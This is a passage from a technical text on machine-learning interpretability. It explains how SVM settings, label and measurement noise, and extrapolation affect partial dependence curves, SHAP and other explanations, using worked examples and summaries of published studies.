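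At the minimum, each weight equals $C$ times the slope of that case's penalty, so it is zero for outcomes inside the band, $C$ for outcomes above it and $-C$ for outcomes below it. Cases exactly on an edge can have any weight between the values on either side of that edge. The cases with nonzero weights are the support vectors. Because training can shift $\beta$ freely, the weights also add up to zero.

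### From the prediction to the PD curve

The bumps have a convenient property. Since the squared distance is a sum over features, each bump is a product of one factor for feature $j$ and one factor for all the others:

$$\exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x - x^{(i)} \rVert^2\big) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma (x_j - x_j^{(i)})^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x_{-j} - x_{-j}^{(i)} \rVert^2\big).$$

PD averages over the other features, which affects only the second factor, and so

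$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma (v - x_j^{(i)})^2\big), \qquad w_i = \frac1n \sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x_{-j}^{(m)} - x_{-j}^{(i)} \rVert^2\big).$$

The PD curve is again a constant plus a weighted sum of bumps, which are now one-dimensional but have the same width. The number $w_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how close case $i$ is on average to all cases, based only on the other features.

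The same $\gamma$ applies to every feature and every region of the data. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its squared differences by 10,000, which has the same effect on that feature as multiplying $\gamma$ by 10,000. The choice of units can therefore change the explanation, so analysts usually rescale all features to the same spread before training. Rescaling does not help when the data are dense in one region and sparse in another. Numata and Tanaka note that the appropriate settings then differ between regions, so a single curve can be too jagged in one part of the range and too smooth in another.

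### What each setting does to the curve

If gamma ($\gamma$) is very high and the model has only one feature, the PD curve spikes at each training case and falls back to $\beta$ in between. With several features, few cases are close to each other in all the other features, so $w_i$ is about $1/n$. Every spike then shrinks to $\alpha_i/n$, and the PD curve looks flat even if the model reproduces every training outcome.

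If $\gamma$ is very low, the bumps are so wide that $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$ is close to $1 - \gamma d^2$ across the whole dataset. Substituting this into the prediction, and using the fact that the weights add up to zero, cancels the squared terms in $x$ and leaves

$$\hat f(x) \approx \text{constant} + 2\gamma \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, \big(x \cdot x^{(i)}\big),$$

which is linear in $x$. Bends and interactions disappear. Since no weight can exceed $C$, the slopes also shrink towards zero unless the analyst raises $C$ as $\gamma$ falls.

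**C.** The positive weights add up to at most $nC/2$, and so do the absolute values of the negative weights. Every prediction, and every point on a PD curve, therefore lies within $nC/2$ of $\beta$. A small $C$ shrinks all effects, but their order and direction may still be right.

**Epsilon.** If all outcomes lie within $\varepsilon$ of a common value, a constant function has no penalty, so the fitted model shows no effect for any feature. With a single feature, any effect smaller than $\varepsilon$ in either direction disappears this way.

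A large $\varepsilon$ can shrink the strongest of several effects while leaving the weakest unchanged. For example, a data set might have four cases, one for each combination of $x_1 = \pm 1$ and $x_2 = \pm 1$, with the outcome $2x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and no noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a large $C$, the fitted values at the four cases are $1.5x_1 + 0.3x_2$. Only the strong effect shrinks, because shrinking a large effect reduces the first part of the training criterion by more than shrinking a small one by the same amount.

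### A worked example

An invented dataset with one feature and five cases is small enough to fit by hand. The regression function is $f(x) = (13x - x^3)/6$, which rises and then levels off. The outcomes are 0 at $x = 0$, 2.5 at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and −2.5 at $x = -1$ and $x = -2$. The noise makes the outcome 0.5 too high at $x = 1$ and 0.5 too low at $x = 2$. By symmetry, $\beta = 0$ and each curve takes opposite values at $x$ and $-x$.

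| | True $f$ | Underfitted: $C = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | Well tuned: $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | Overfitted: $C = 10$, $\gamma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 0.5$ | 1.06 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| $x = 1$ | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| $x = 1.5$ | 2.69 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 0.41 |
| $x = 2$ | 3.00 | 0.81 | 2.49 | 2.50 |
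| Typical error on the training cases | | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Typical distance from $f$ at ±0.5 and ±1.5 | | 1.45 | 0.14 | 1.72 |

(The typical values in the last two rows are root mean squares.)

In the underfitted model, the four cases with nonzero outcomes all lie outside the band and have the largest weight allowed, 0.5 in absolute size. The curve has roughly the right shape but less than a third of the right height. Raising $C$ to 10 removes this limit, and the solution becomes

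$$\hat f(x) = 3.81\Big(\exp\!\big(-0.2(x-1)^2\big) - \exp\!\big(-0.2(x+1)^2\big)\Big).$$

Only the cases at 1 and −1 are support vectors, and they lie on the edge of the band. The others lie inside it and do not affect the curve.

The overfitted model reproduces all five outcomes, including their noise, and its predictions fall almost to zero between them. Someone reading its curve would conclude that the outcome drops sharply just above $x = 1$. If the model had a second feature on which the five cases differed widely, the spikes in the partial dependence (PD) curve would be only 0.5 high instead of 2.5.

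### The simulation with three learners

In the simulation by Molnar and colleagues, with the outcome $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, the SVM came closer to the true PD curves than the underfitted linear regression and the overfitted random forest. SLDS LMU's *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, a set of lecture slides from a statistics group in Munich, gives the distribution of the features, which is needed to work out the true curves. There are three independent features, each uniform between −3 and 3, and $X_3$ has no effect. Every feature has mean 0 and a mean square of 3, so

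$$\mathrm{PD}_1(v) = v^2, \qquad \mathrm{PD}_2(v) = 3 + v, \qquad \mathrm{PD}_3(v) = 3.$$

The interaction drops out of all three curves because its average is zero. That average depends on the range of the features as much as on the formula. If the features were uniform between 0 and 1, the true curve for $X_2$ would be $\tfrac13 - 1.5v$, which falls instead of rising.

The SVM's success fits the general rule that better models give better explanations, but the rule does not hold for every individual curve. The variance of $f$ is 235.2, of which the interaction contributes 225, $X_1^2$ contributes 7.2 and $X_2$ contributes 3. With unlimited data, a linear regression without an interaction term would return $3 + x_2$. That model explains only about 1% of the variance of the outcome, but its PD curves for $X_2$ and $X_3$ are exactly right. Only its curve for $X_1$ is wrong, because it is a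 flat line instead of a parabola.

With 1,000 cases, the regression's slope for $X_2$ would differ from 1 by about 0.4 by chance. Even someone who knew $f$ and drew its PD curve from 1,000 cases would typically get the slope wrong by almost 0.3, because the sample average of $X_1$ would not be exactly zero.

The simulation also cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the learner. The regression function is smooth, and an SVM with a radial kernel builds smooth functions, while a forest approximates slopes with steps. On a process with sudden jumps, the forest's curves might well be more accurate.

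### A benchmark with a hundred physics equations

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, compared ten learners on 100 equations from physics. They used 1,000 noise-free training cases per equation and applied each explanation method to both the fitted model and the true equation. The true equation's explanation therefore serves as the standard for importance scores and contributions to single predictions, as a true effect does for curves.

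One measure was the cosine similarity between the two lists of importance scores, which is 1 when the scores have the same proportions. With SHAP, the median for the SVM was 1.00. This is weak evidence of a good match, because the median for linear regression, one of the least accurate learners in the study, was also 1.00, and randomly assigned scores reached 0.83 for the SVM. Importance scores over a whole dataset are mostly positive, so the cosine similarity between two lists of them is unlikely to be negative.

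A stricter measure, which also compares the sizes of the scores, separated the learners more clearly. Linear models did worse, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. Aldeia and de França conclude that better models tend to give better explanations, but they also cite the SVM as an example of an imperfect model that still gave reasonable ones.

The study provides little information about the three SVM settings $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, because its search for the best SVM varied only the type of kernel and the degree of the polynomial kernel, and left these settings at the software's defaults. The defaults for $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are 1 and 0.1, in the units of the outcome. With these defaults, an SVM would return a constant if an equation's values all lay within 0.1 of each other.

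Four additional test functions, harder than most of the physics equations, produced more informative failures. One of them, $6.87 + 11\cos(7.23x^3)$, depends on only one of five features. No learner predicted it well, and one formula found by the symbolic regression program ITEA used all five features, so the explanation assigned importance to irrelevant ones. On another function, ITEA's prediction error was zero to two decimal places, but the median cosine similarity between its SHAP values for single predictions and the true ones was −0.61, so they pointed mostly in the wrong direction.

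### Studies that vary the settings

Isolating the effect of a setting requires changing it while keeping everything else fixed. Bensmail (2025) did this in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* with logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model predicted whether a tissue sample was a tumour from the activity of 1,000 genes. Its setting $C$ controls how heavily errors are penalised relative to large coefficients, as in an SVM. Bensmail fitted models with 100 values of $C$ on each of 100 splits of the data. This kind of model has only one solution for given data and a given $C$, so any difference between models within a split is due to $C$.

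Models with low and high $C$ differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with low $C$ and in none with high $C$. The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits with low $C$ and in 87 with high $C$.

Researchers often average explanations over a range of settings, hoping for a more stable result. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this with ranges of $C$ centred on different values. The centre of the range correlated strongly with the $C$ of the fitted model that the averaged list of top genes most resembled (rank correlation 0.92).

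Such penalties matter partly because features can be correlated. SLDS LMU give an example with five features whose true coefficients are all 0.2, two of which have a correlation of 0.98. A lasso soon drops one of the pair and gives the other a coefficient about 1.5 times higher. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, gives both similar coefficients when the penalty is strong. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem in boosted trees. Models with different settings but similar errors can rank correlated features differently, because importance tends to concentrate on whichever of them the early splits happen to use.

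In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to recognise attacks in internet traffic. They varied the number of cases per training step, the share of data used for training, and the optimisation method. The features with the highest SHAP values changed each time, while the usual measures of accuracy changed by at most 0.1%.

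This evidence is weaker than it appears. On the same dataset, the top features also changed when only the random seed differed, so the settings may not be the cause. About 99.4% of the cases were attacks, so a model that always predicts an attack would be 99.4% accurate, and a 0.1% difference in accuracy is not negligible. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is better suited to such unbalanced data, varied by up to 2%.

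The largest study of this kind concerns saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a prediction about an image. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) analysed 30,000 small image-recognition networks that shared an architecture and random seed but had randomly chosen settings. They measured how much changing the settings altered the prediction for an image and how much it altered the saliency map. Among the most accurate networks, the predictions depended little on the settings, but for most saliency methods the maps varied about as much as they did among weaker networks.

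Karimi and colleagues see this as a defect of the explanation methods, because they think the settings should affect an explanation mainly by changing the prediction. But several of these methods use the slopes of the network's output, and two networks can make the same prediction while having different slopes around it. The maps may therefore describe real differences between the networks.

### What tuning for test error can and cannot do

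Analysts usually tune an SVM by cross-validation. They list candidate values of $C$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ and keep the combination with the lowest average error on the held-out parts. The lowest of many error estimates is partly luck, so it understates the error on new cases. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends nested cross-validation, which measures error on an outer set of cases not used to choose the settings. It also advises including flexible models among the candidates, since tuning can't make a linear regression fit a curve.

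Tuning improves explanations by removing large errors. Settings that erase an important effect or reproduce the noise raise the error on new cases, so cross-validation tends to reject them. In the worked example, it would easily select the middle model over the other two. If the features are independent, a lower test error also tightens the bound on the error of every PD curve. The settings that score best depend partly on how noisy the data are.

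But the procedure compares predictions with outcomes and does not check the model's slopes. The well-tuned model in the example has a slope of 2.50 at $x = 0$, where the true slope is 2.17, and 1.37 at $x = 1$, where the true slope is 1.67. At $x = 2$ its slope is −0.49, while the true curve is still rising with a slope of 0.17, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the outcome has begun to decline.

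A model whose predictions contain a small, fast wave can even have a lower test error than a model with more accurate slopes. If the truth is $f(x) = x$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the model $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ has a lower mean squared error than the model $0.8x$ (0.001 against 0.013), but its slope is wrong by up to 5, while the slope of $0.8x$ is wrong by only 0.2.

A second limitation is that test error gives little weight to weak effects. In the simulation with three learners, a model that captured everything except the effect of $X_2$ would explain only about one percentage point less of the outcome's variance. If one combination of settings recovers this effect and another misses it but fits the interaction slightly better, cross-validation will select the second.

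Finally, the settings that predict best usually add some bias to reduce variance, and that trade-off may not give the best PD curve. This explains why the overfitted XGBoost had the better PD curve for $x_1$ in the process with correlated features that Heiß and colleagues simulated. With 1,250 cases and held-out data, tuning reduced the curve's variance from 0.086 to 0.012 but raised its bias from 0.32 to 0.54, and the added bias outweighed the reduction in variance.

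## How noise in the data changes the explanation

The effect of noise on an explanation depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the outcome, such as a wrongly recorded diagnosis, usually leaves the regression function $f$ unchanged and only makes it harder to estimate. But noise in a feature, such as a cuff misreading a patient's blood pressure, changes the function that the algorithm learns. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data would describe the cuff's readings rather than the pressure in the artery.

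### Noise in the outcome

If the noise averages zero at every $x$, the average outcome at $x$ stays the same, and so do all true effects. But fitted models vary more from one training sample to the next. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) derives this for a straight line. When the feature is free of noise, the fitted slope is correct on average, and its variance is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of cases and the feature's variance. If the noise variance doubles, it therefore takes twice as many cases to estimate the slope with the same precision.

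Tuning then adds a bias. An analyst who sees that a model predicts held-out cases badly will choose a smoother or simpler one, and simpler models tend to have flatter effect curves. The size of this flattening is easy to work out for one feature with variance 1, a true slope $\beta$, $n$ cases and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares slope has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Multiplying it by a factor $c$ below 1 reduces that variance but introduces a bias, and the expected squared error of the slope is

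$$(1-c)^2\beta^2 + c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The following factors are for a noise variance of 25.

| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| True slope 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With 100 cases, the model that predicts best on average recovers only 80% of the strong effect and half of the weak one. This shrinkage disappears as the sample grows. According to *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), random forests also typically shrink effects when the sample is finite and the analyst restricts the trees. In an SVM, a smaller $C$, a lower $\gamma$ or a larger $\varepsilon$ can do the same.

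In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) added label noise to four real datasets by flipping some yes-or-no outcomes, then fitted decision trees of different depths. More noise widened the gap between training and held-out error for trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation then selected shallower trees. Using a shallower tree can remove whole effects from an explanation. For example, a tree with a single split uses only one feature, so the effect curves of all the others are flat.

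### When outcome noise changes the target

Label noise is an exception to the rule that outcome noise leaves $f$ alone, because a flipped label is not off by zero on average. If the true probability of a yes is $p(x)$ and each label is wrong with probability $q$, the recorded labels follow

$$q + (1 - 2q)\,p(x).$$

Every effect on the probability shrinks to $1 - 2q$ times its true size, where $q$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, however many cases there are. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over all cases, the effects would shrink to between 84% and 23% of their true size.

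The shrinkage is invisible in a chart that shows only each feature's share of the total importance. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome depended on $X_1$ but not on an independent feature $X_2$. They flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels and fitted decision trees with at most two levels of splits. A tree's built-in importance score for a feature adds up how much the splits on that feature improve the fit to the training labels. $X_1$ received 100% of the importance both without noise and with a quarter of the labels flipped, although accuracy fell from 100% to 72%.

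With half of the labels flipped, the outcome is random and neither feature affects it. The tree's accuracy was 50%, yet $X_1$ received 39% of the importance and $X_2$ 61%. In a variant with slightly correlated features, $X_2$ received all of it. The shares must add up to 100%, even when the tree has fitted only chance patterns. Ayad and colleagues rescale their SHAP and LIME scores to add up to 1, which also hides the loss of overall importance.

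Errors in the outcome can also depend on the characteristics of each case. If people with high incomes understate them in a survey, every feature that raises income will appear to raise it less than it does. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), which links survey answers to administrative records, reviews why errors of this kind bias a linear model even when they affect only the outcome.

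With $\varepsilon = 0$, support vector regression minimises absolute errors, so with enough data it approaches the median outcome at each $x$ rather than the mean. The two are equal if the noise is symmetric. Suppose instead that the noise is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $x$ and then shifted down by $x$. Its mean is zero, but its median is $-0.31x$. With unlimited data, support vector regression would underestimate the slope by 0.31, while a learner that minimises squared errors would estimate it correctly.

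### Noise in a feature

To describe noise in a feature, it helps to write $X$ for the underlying quantity and $W = X + U$ for the recorded value. The error $U$ averages zero and is unrelated to $X$ and to the noise in the outcome. Suppose the outcome follows a straight line with slope $\beta$ in $X$. The slope of the best straight line in $W$ is the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, but it adds to the variance. The slope is therefore $s\beta$, with

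$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

This number is called the reliability ratio. With a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, it is $4/5 = 0.8$, so the estimated effect shrinks by a fifth. It shrinks because extreme readings partly result from extreme errors. If $X$ has a mean of zero and both $X$ and $U$ are normally distributed, cases with a reading of 5 have an average true value of only 4.

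For normal distributions the whole curve can be worked out. Among cases with the reading $w$, the true value is normal with mean $sw$ and variance $(1-s)\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The average of $X^2$ among them is the squared mean plus the variance,

$$E[X^2 \mid W = w] = s^2w^2 + (1-s)\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

so a quadratic term shrinks by $s^2$, here 0.64. The next table gives the curve that a perfect learner would find for several processes, all with variances of 4 and 1.

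| Average outcome given the true values | Average outcome given the readings |
|---|---|
| $x$ | $0.8w$ |
| $x^2$ | $0.64w^2 + 0.8$ |
| $x_1x_2$, independent and both noisy | $0.64w_1w_2$ |
| $\sin(2x)$ | $0.20\sin(1.6w)$ |

Noise in the data weakens curvature and interactions more than linear trends, and it almost erases fast oscillations. A process with thresholds or oscillations can therefore look smooth and nearly linear in an effect plot, even when the model has no error.

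The factor $s^2$ depends on the distribution being normal. Ting gives a different approximation for small errors, $1/(1 + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(U)/\mathrm{Var}(X))$, which is 0.5 when $\mathrm{Var}(X) = 4$ and $\mathrm{Var}(U) = 1$. His simulations use uniformly distributed features. For such a feature with the same variances, the coefficient of the squared term in the best-fitting quadratic shrinks to 0.42 times its true value.

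Measurement error also makes a straight line bend when the feature is evenly spread. Suppose $y = 2x$, with $x$ between −5 and 5, and the error has the same standard deviation as $x$. The curve fitted to the readings has 66% of the true slope in the middle of the range and 36% at a reading of 5. A reader of this curve would conclude that the effect levels off at both ends, although it is constant.

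Measurement error also shrinks importance scores, but not all by the same factor. For a linear effect of an independent, normally distributed feature, permutation importance based on squared error is multiplied by $s$, and the mean absolute SHAP value by $\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.89 in the example. The ranking of features can therefore depend on how accurately each one was measured. Suppose two independent features have the same true variance. The first has a slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, and the second has a slope of 0.8 and no measurement error. The first has the stronger effect in the process, but the second has the larger fitted slope, mean absolute SHAP value and permutation importance.

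### Flexible models and test error do not help

A more powerful model does not necessarily correct for noise in the inputs. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) used the line $y = 2x$ to train a neural network on 1,000 cases with noisy inputs, then measured how strongly its predictions varied with the true outcome. When the error was as large as the spread of the feature, the predictions covered only about half of the true range. When the error was a third as large, they covered about 90%. Linear regression gave the same results, and so did the network with different penalties on large weights.

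Small measurement errors matter when the real variation is also small. Astronomers estimate the properties of a star from its brightness at many wavelengths, and Ting puts the real variation between stars at no more than about 10% of the brightness. A measurement error of 1% then shrinks the estimated effect of a single wavelength by 1%, but an error of 10%, which is normal for distant stars, halves it.

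Test error does not show whether a model has learned the curve for the readings instead of the underlying relationship, because the held-out cases contain the same kind of noise. That curve is the best possible predictor from readings, so a model that recovered the underlying relationship would usually predict worse. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) demonstrates this with BART, which adds up many small decision trees, and the paper's own version, meBART, which estimates the true feature values along with the trees. One of the paper's processes jumps from −1 to 1 at $x = 0$, with a reliability of 0.9. At a reading of 0.1, the average outcome is only 0.66 because the true value is below zero in some of those cases, so the curve for the readings has a slope in place of the jump.

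For each of four such processes, meBART had the lowest median error in recovering the true function across 100 simulated datasets, but it had little or no advantage on noisy test cases. It also had no clear advantage in prediction on real data from 375 stem cell transplants, where the models used the diversity of the patient's gut bacteria to predict the days until the transplanted cells began to work. The mean squared errors in cross-validation were 19.1 for BART and 19.5 for meBART, a difference well within chance, so test error gave no reason to prefer either curve, although meBART's was clearly smoother.

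Whether the shrunken curve is wrong depends on its use. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that the shrunken slope is the best linear prediction from the readings, so it needs no correction if the aim is prediction. Someone who used it to estimate the effect of intervening on the underlying quantity would underestimate that effect. The shrunken curve correctly describes the effect of the recorded feature, in a process that includes the measuring instrument.

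### How a clean feature picks up the lost effect

The effect that a noisy feature loses can reappear in another feature. Suppose the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, and a second feature $X_2$ has no effect of its own. Both have a variance of 4. $X_2$ is recorded exactly and $X_1$ with an error variance of 1. If the features have the correlation $\rho$, a linear regression with unlimited data finds the slopes

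$$b_1 = \frac{16 - c^2}{20 - c^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{c}{20 - c^2}, \qquad c = 4\rho.$$

| Correlation | Slope for noisy $X_1$ (true value 1) | Slope for clean $X_2$ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the feature that does nothing has a larger effect in the regression than the one that determines the outcome. The regression is still correct to use $X_2$, because among cases with the same reading for $X_1$, those with a higher $X_2$ tend to have a higher true $X_1$, so $X_2$ improves the prediction. The noisy feature loses more than a fifth of its effect because only the variation of $X_1$ among cases with the same $X_2$ now counts as signal. At a correlation of 0.9 that variance is only 0.76, so the share of the effect that remains is $0.76/(0.76 + 1) = 0.43$.

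The PD and ALE curves of this model are straight lines with exactly these slopes, so neither method removes the problem. A larger error in $X_1$ shifts the slope of $X_2$ more, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes for linear regression in general. The direction of the shift depends on the correlation between the two features, and if it were negative, $X_2$ would appear to lower the outcome. In a medical dataset, part of the effect of blood pressure or diet could appear as an effect of a more precisely recorded feature, such as age.

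Having several noisy measurements of the same quantity improves the predictions but not the individual effects. Ting shows that predictions shrink less as the number of correlated features grows, because independent errors partly cancel. With five sensors that all measure a quantity of variance 4 with an error variance of 1, the best prediction recovers 95% of the true slope when all the readings rise together. But each sensor's PD curve has only 19% of the true slope, so all five curves would look nearly flat even though the quantity has a strong effect.

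### Recovering the underlying effect

If the reliability ratio $s$ is known and the effect is linear, an analyst can correct the slope by dividing it by $s$. The correlation between two independent measurements of the same cases estimates $s$. For more complex models, Ting proposes LatentNN, which treats the true inputs of the training cases as unknowns and fits them together with the network's weights. A penalty keeps each estimated input close to its measured value. The correction works best when the measurement error is less than about half of the true spread (a reliability above about 0.8).

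LatentNN and meBART both need the size of the measurement error as an input, because the recorded data alone do not determine it. Suppose all variables are normal, the true slope is 1 and the feature is measured with a reliability of 0.8. A process with a slope of 0.8, an exactly measured feature and slightly more outcome noise would produce the same distribution of readings and outcomes. No algorithm can use the recorded data to tell these two processes apart, however many cases there are. To find the size of the error, the analyst needs repeated measurements, a calibration study or the instrument's specification.

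### A simulated electric arc furnace

A 2024 study tested how noise affects explanations in an industrial setting. The researchers used a simulator of an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel with an electric current, because the simulator's sensitivities (the slopes of the output with respect to each input) are known. They also used a toy polynomial, whose slopes follow from its formula. They generated about 10,000 cases, added random noise in proportion to each feature's range, and repeated the experiment 50 times at various noise levels.

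The models included linear regression, a neural network and XGBoost. The researchers explained individual predictions with five methods:

- the gradient, which is the slope of the model at the case itself,
- smooth gradients, which average the slopes over a small neighbourhood,
- a local version of ALE, computed only from the nearest neighbours of the case,
- LIME,
- SHAP.

A score then measured how well each explanation agreed with the known sensitivities. Random explanations scored about 0.55 on average, so a score near one half means an explanation contains no information about the process.

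Slope-based explanations got worse as the models did. When the noise was so strong that no model predicted better than a constant, all the average scores lay between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than random. The researchers conclude that models that capture the process better also give more correct explanations.

The experiment supports this conclusion across noise levels, where the same noise damages both the model and the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models trained on the same data has the better explanation. Scaling the noise to each feature's range makes the test easier in one respect. If the features have similarly shaped distributions, they are all about equally reliable, and linear effects shrink by about the same factor. In a real furnace, some sensors are much noisier than others, which can change how the explanation ranks the features.

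A little noise initially improved the slope-based explanations of XGBoost. A tree model's slope is zero between its steps and undefined at them. Noise in the training data probably helped by varying the positions of the steps from tree to tree, which makes the sum of the trees smoother.

*Just add noise* (2026) deliberately adds a tiny random amount to every feature to address a different problem. Importance scores built into tree models tend to favour features with many distinct values, because these offer more places to split. The added noise gives every feature many distinct values. In a check on 33 datasets, the median ratio of test error with the noise to test error without it was 1.00 for random forests and 0.99 for XGBoost. The noise does not noticeably shrink effects, because its variance is negligible next to that of the features.

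### Whether SHAP and LIME failed the test

SHAP and LIME had low scores in the furnace study even without noise. This is not a serious finding, because the two methods are designed to measure something other than the sensitivities. For example, suppose the exact function is $3x_1 + x_2$, and in one case $x_1$ is 0.1 above its average and $x_2$ is 2 above. The slopes are 3 and 1, but the SHAP values are 0.3 and 2, because SHAP multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its average. Both explanations are correct, even though they rank the features in opposite orders.

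For models with interactions, even a plot of a feature's SHAP values against the feature does not generally show how the prediction responds to that feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that changing one feature can also change the SHAP values of the others, and the plot omits those changes. The plot does show how the prediction changes if each SHAP value depends only on its own feature.

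LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, but the neighbourhood can be wide. The standard software also sorts numerical features into a few ranges by default before fitting, so a coefficient compares cases in the same range as the explained case with cases outside it, rather than measuring a slope.

A fairer test would compare the SHAP values of the fitted model with those of the simulator, as Aldeia and de França did with their physics equations. The low scores on noise-free data are therefore weak evidence of how well SHAP and LIME describe the furnace. But they show that a reader who treats a SHAP value as a sensitivity will often be wrong, with or without noise.

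Other measures rank the methods differently. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and measures how well it reproduces the model's output. PD is provably the best method by this standard when features are independent, but SHAP comes closer to it when they are dependent. The averages leave out one real dataset on which the PD reconstruction of an SVM did far worse than predicting the SVM's mean output. The paper acknowledges that leaving it out removed the clearest real example of how badly PD can fail when features depend on each other.

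## Explaining a model where it had no training data

PD can fail badly when features are dependent because it requires the model to extrapolate to cases unlike any in the training data. Training minimises errors on the training cases, so it does nothing to prevent absurd predictions elsewhere.

In one kind of extrapolation, a single value lies outside the observed range, such as a patient aged 95 when nobody in the training data was over 80. This is easy to notice because it shows on the axis of the plot, and most software draws curves only between the lowest and highest observed values. In the other kind, every value is ordinary but the combination never occurs. Grömping gives the example of a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. Many people are six and many are 193 cm tall, so a plot of either feature alone would show nothing unusual.

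### What models predict outside their data

Each family of models has its own default behaviour away from the training data:

- A linear regression continues its line.
- A decision tree makes the same prediction for every case beyond its last split. Random forests and boosted trees average or add up many trees, so they level off too.
- An SVM with a radial kernel returns to its constant $\beta$, as described earlier.
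- A neural network with ReLU units becomes linear. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is two straight pieces joined at a kink. Along any straight line through the feature space, the whole network has a finite number of kinks, and after the last one its prediction is a straight line.

The statistics blog freerangestats.info (2016) plotted predictions beyond the training range for a linear regression, a neural network, XGBoost and a random forest, and reported that the two tree-based methods had particular difficulty. Their predictions level off outside that range, which is wrong only if the process does not level off there too, and the training data cannot show whether it does.

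An example with one feature shows how much the default matters. The five training cases lie at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$, and the outcome equals $x$ in each. The SVM uses $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Network A computes $\max(0, x)$, and network B computes $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 5)$.

| $x$ | Linear regression | Fully grown tree | SVM | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
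| 1 to 5 (training cases) | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 4.4 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 3.0 | 15 | −5 |

All five models fit the training cases perfectly. With a single feature, the PD curve is the prediction function, so the table also gives the five effect curves. When extended to 15, the SVM's curve peaks a little above 5 and then declines to 3. The decline contains no information about the process. It would look the same whether the true outcome kept rising, levelled off or collapsed, because 3 is the SVM's constant.

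The two networks differ only in a unit that outputs zero for every training case. Standard training adjusts a unit's weights only through cases for which its output is above zero. Unless a penalty shrank its weights, this unit would therefore keep its random starting weights, and the direction of the curve beyond 5 would be random too. Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI is explainable artificial intelligence) that models fitted to the same data with similarly high test performance can disagree wherever they extrapolate.

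### How explanation methods create unrealistic cases

Partial dependence (PD), permutation importance and the interventional version of SHAP all change some features of a case while keeping the others fixed. If the features depend on each other, this produces combinations of values that do not occur.

For example, suppose that plants grow 1 cm more than average in a warm greenhouse and 1 cm less in a cool one, and that light makes no difference. In the training data, half of the greenhouses are warm and bright, and the other half are cool and dim. A forest of two trees is fitted to these data. One tree splits on temperature and the other on light, and either split fits the data perfectly. The forest averages the two trees:

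| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 (true value 1) | 0 (true value 1) |
| Cool | 0 (true value −1) | −1 (true value −1) |

The forest has no error on any greenhouse that exists, but the three methods also use its predictions for the other two combinations.

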